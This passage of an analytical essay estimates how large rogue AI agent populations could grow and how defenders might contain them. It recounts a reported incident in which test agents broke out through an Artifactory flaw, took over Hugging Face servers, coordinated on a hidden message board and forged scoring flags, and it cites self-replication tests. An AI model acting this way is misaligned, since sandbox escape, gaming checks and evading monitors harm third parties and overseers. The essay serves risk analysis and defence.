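METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly concluded that it would probably be impractical for the authorities to shut down stealthy clusters of rogue agents, according to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR still gave low priority to setting a specific test threshold for this threat and focused on measuring general autonomy and adaptability.

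The other side argues that a population becomes easier to find as it grows. More agents need more money, more machines and more contact with outsiders, and each leaves evidence. The authorities may not be able to stop agents from committing online crimes, but they can make it harder to spend the proceeds on GPUs. They have the most influence over new hardware, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and could be more careful about who receives them. Older GPUs would gradually wear out or become too slow to matter.

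The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who think rogue agents would be hard to eliminate generally don't claim that the agents could obtain 5% of the world's GPUs or compete with a large company. Their opponents mostly argue that the authorities could keep a population small, which is easier than finding every machine. A few hundred agents on scattered gaming cards could plausibly survive a determined search, but hundreds of thousands, many of them on large servers, would be much harder to hide and pay for.

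### How long copying takes

A population also needs time to spread. The time to send a model is:

seconds = size in gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ speed in megabits per second

| Model file | 20 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 10,000 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB (Qwen3.8-27B at 3 bits) | 67 minutes | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1.4 TB (Kimi K3 at exactly 4 bits) | 6.5 days | 31 hours | 19 minutes |
| 1.56 TB (Kimi K3's actual files) | 7.2 days | 35 hours | 21 minutes |
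| 4 TB (stolen model, middle assumption) | 18.5 days | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |

The slowest column is typical of home uploads, and the fastest is typical of a good data-center connection. New hosts can download an open model from a public site, so the upload speed of existing hosts often doesn't matter. A stolen model has to leave its owner's network first, and the owner might notice an unexpected transfer of several terabytes.

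Copying a small model's file hardly slows the population's growth. Going from one gaming PC to the 17,000 obtained in the middle case takes about 14 doublings. If each doubling took only as long as sending the file at 100 megabits per second, this growth could take just over three hours. But Anthropic's experiments with small models suggested a doubling time of days, because an agent also has to find a machine, break into it and get the model running. With a doubling time of three days, the same growth would take about six weeks.

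This gives defenders time to respond. A population that doubles every three days grows by about 26% a day, so it would shrink if defenders removed more than about a fifth of its machines daily. Faster break-ins would raise that threshold. Awesome Agents' *AI builds its first zero-day, agents self-replicate, o3 lands* summarizes tests by Palisade Research in which frontier models exploited security flaws and set up software to run a model on other machines. The models' success rate rose from 5% to 81% in twelve months. The tests are strong evidence that agents can carry out the steps of copying themselves, but they don't show how many real machines agents could take over or keep.

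### Where the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran

Sourbut distinguishes four types of rogue activity: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorized access to a system, as human criminals do every day. Full escape and insider infiltration are still hypothetical.

An estimate of a rogue population's size depends on where the agents' models run. An agent that breaks out of its test environment can act on computers all over the internet while its model stays in the developer's data center. It joins a population outside the developer's control only if its model also runs on hardware the developer can't switch off.

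During the attack on Hugging Face, the company couldn't tell whether the agents used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one", according to its first statement, which the Italian site noze quotes. The agents were in fact running in OpenAI's research environment as part of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws.

According to OpenAI, the agents had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal server running a program called Artifactory. From July 8, they exploited an unknown flaw in that program to reach the internet. They found Hugging Face passwords and access keys that people had accidentally published, then uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal more. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets and gained administrator control of a group of servers.

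The agents left simple scripts on those servers. Every five seconds, a script fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, carried out any new ones and uploaded the results. The agents used another company's customer account for storage and a program hosted on the cloud service Modal as a relay. The language models that chose the commands ran at OpenAI throughout. The agents had therefore broken out of one company and into another, but they had not fully escaped, and their attack did not increase the number of agents hosted outside their developer's control.

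OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping its own jobs, but it took a long time to do so. An operator can limit a population this way only if it knows the agents are running. A monitoring tool had flagged earlier activity in the same tests on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to end. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after the intrusion had ended. It had reportedly shut down all jobs using that family of models by July 23, but on July 29 it found and stopped one more version that was still running.

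### Whether numbers make up for weaker models

By the middle estimate, the population on gaming PCs could do more routine work than the one on servers. On gaming PCs, 4,250 agents running Qwen3.8-27B at 45 tokens per second each could attempt about 120,000 tasks like those in DeepSWE per day and solve about 47,000. On servers, 2,400 agents running Kimi K3 at 20 tokens per second each could attempt about 36,000 per day and solve about 24,500. But the larger total would consist mostly of easier tasks, and even many copies of the smaller model might never solve some of the harder ones.

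Many agents help most when the work splits into independent parts, such as checking a million internet addresses for an old security flaw. They help much less when each step depends on the one before:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share done in order + remaining share ÷ number of agents)

If a fifth of the work has to be done in order, even 1,000 agents finish it only about five times faster than one.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a low success rate. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If attempts were independent, ten agents making one attempt each would have a 65% chance of at least one success at that rate, and 30 agents would have a 96% chance. But in a real network, failed attempts can alert the defenders. If each attempt had a 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of 30 attempts alerted them. If every copy gets stuck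 at the same step, adding copies increases the risk of detection without improving the chance of success.

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far of what large numbers of agents can do together. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They wrote messages in the names of folders they created on the Artifactory server.

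The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this could have ruined their own chances of passing the test. One agent coordinated several projects and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents developed rules for claiming tasks, vetoing plans and telling others to stop.

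Hundreds of agents also spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. To pass the test, an agent had to submit a secret text called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, but within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving them. They assumed that the scoring software would read a record of their work and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI had not built that check, so the flags would apparently have passed. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' efforts to defeat the imagined check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

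The message board probably made the mistake worse, since newcomers learned of the supposed check from agents that already believed in it. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to misread the same evidence in the same way. A population of several different models might catch more of its errors, though this attack involved two models and the mistake still persisted.

These findings are somewhat uncertain because the records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents in the attack also ran frontier models, so the results don't show that 700 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model could organize themselves equally well.

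Agents can also build on each other's work without running at the same time. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found a signing key and software that earlier agents had left on the Artifactory server, and used them to regain administrator access. Removing the agents from a network may achieve little if their tools and stolen passwords remain.

### How the lag affects both sides

A rogue population running open models can become more capable without new machines. For example, agents running Qwen3.6-27B could switch to the much better Qwen3.8-27B after a download of a few minutes, because the two models need nearly the same amount of memory. But the new model might have different goals or refuse to continue.

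Better compression would increase the number of suitable machines. A version of Qwen3.8-27B that fit on 12 GB cards without the 2-bit version's loss of ability could roughly double the high figure of 37 million.

Defenders have far more hardware, and the lag of 4 to 8 months gives them a head start in fixing security flaws. The head start protects only machines whose owners install the fixes, and many home computers and routers go years without them.

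Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face analyzed the attackers' software with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Hugging Face advised other companies to have such a model ready before an attack, so that a closed model's safety rules can't block their work and stolen passwords don't leave their systems.

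In the same report, Axios's sources said the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A ban could deny a rogue population future improvements, but it would also take the same models away from defenders who obeyed it. It would not remove the copies people have already downloaded, which are enough to run every open-model case in the estimate above.
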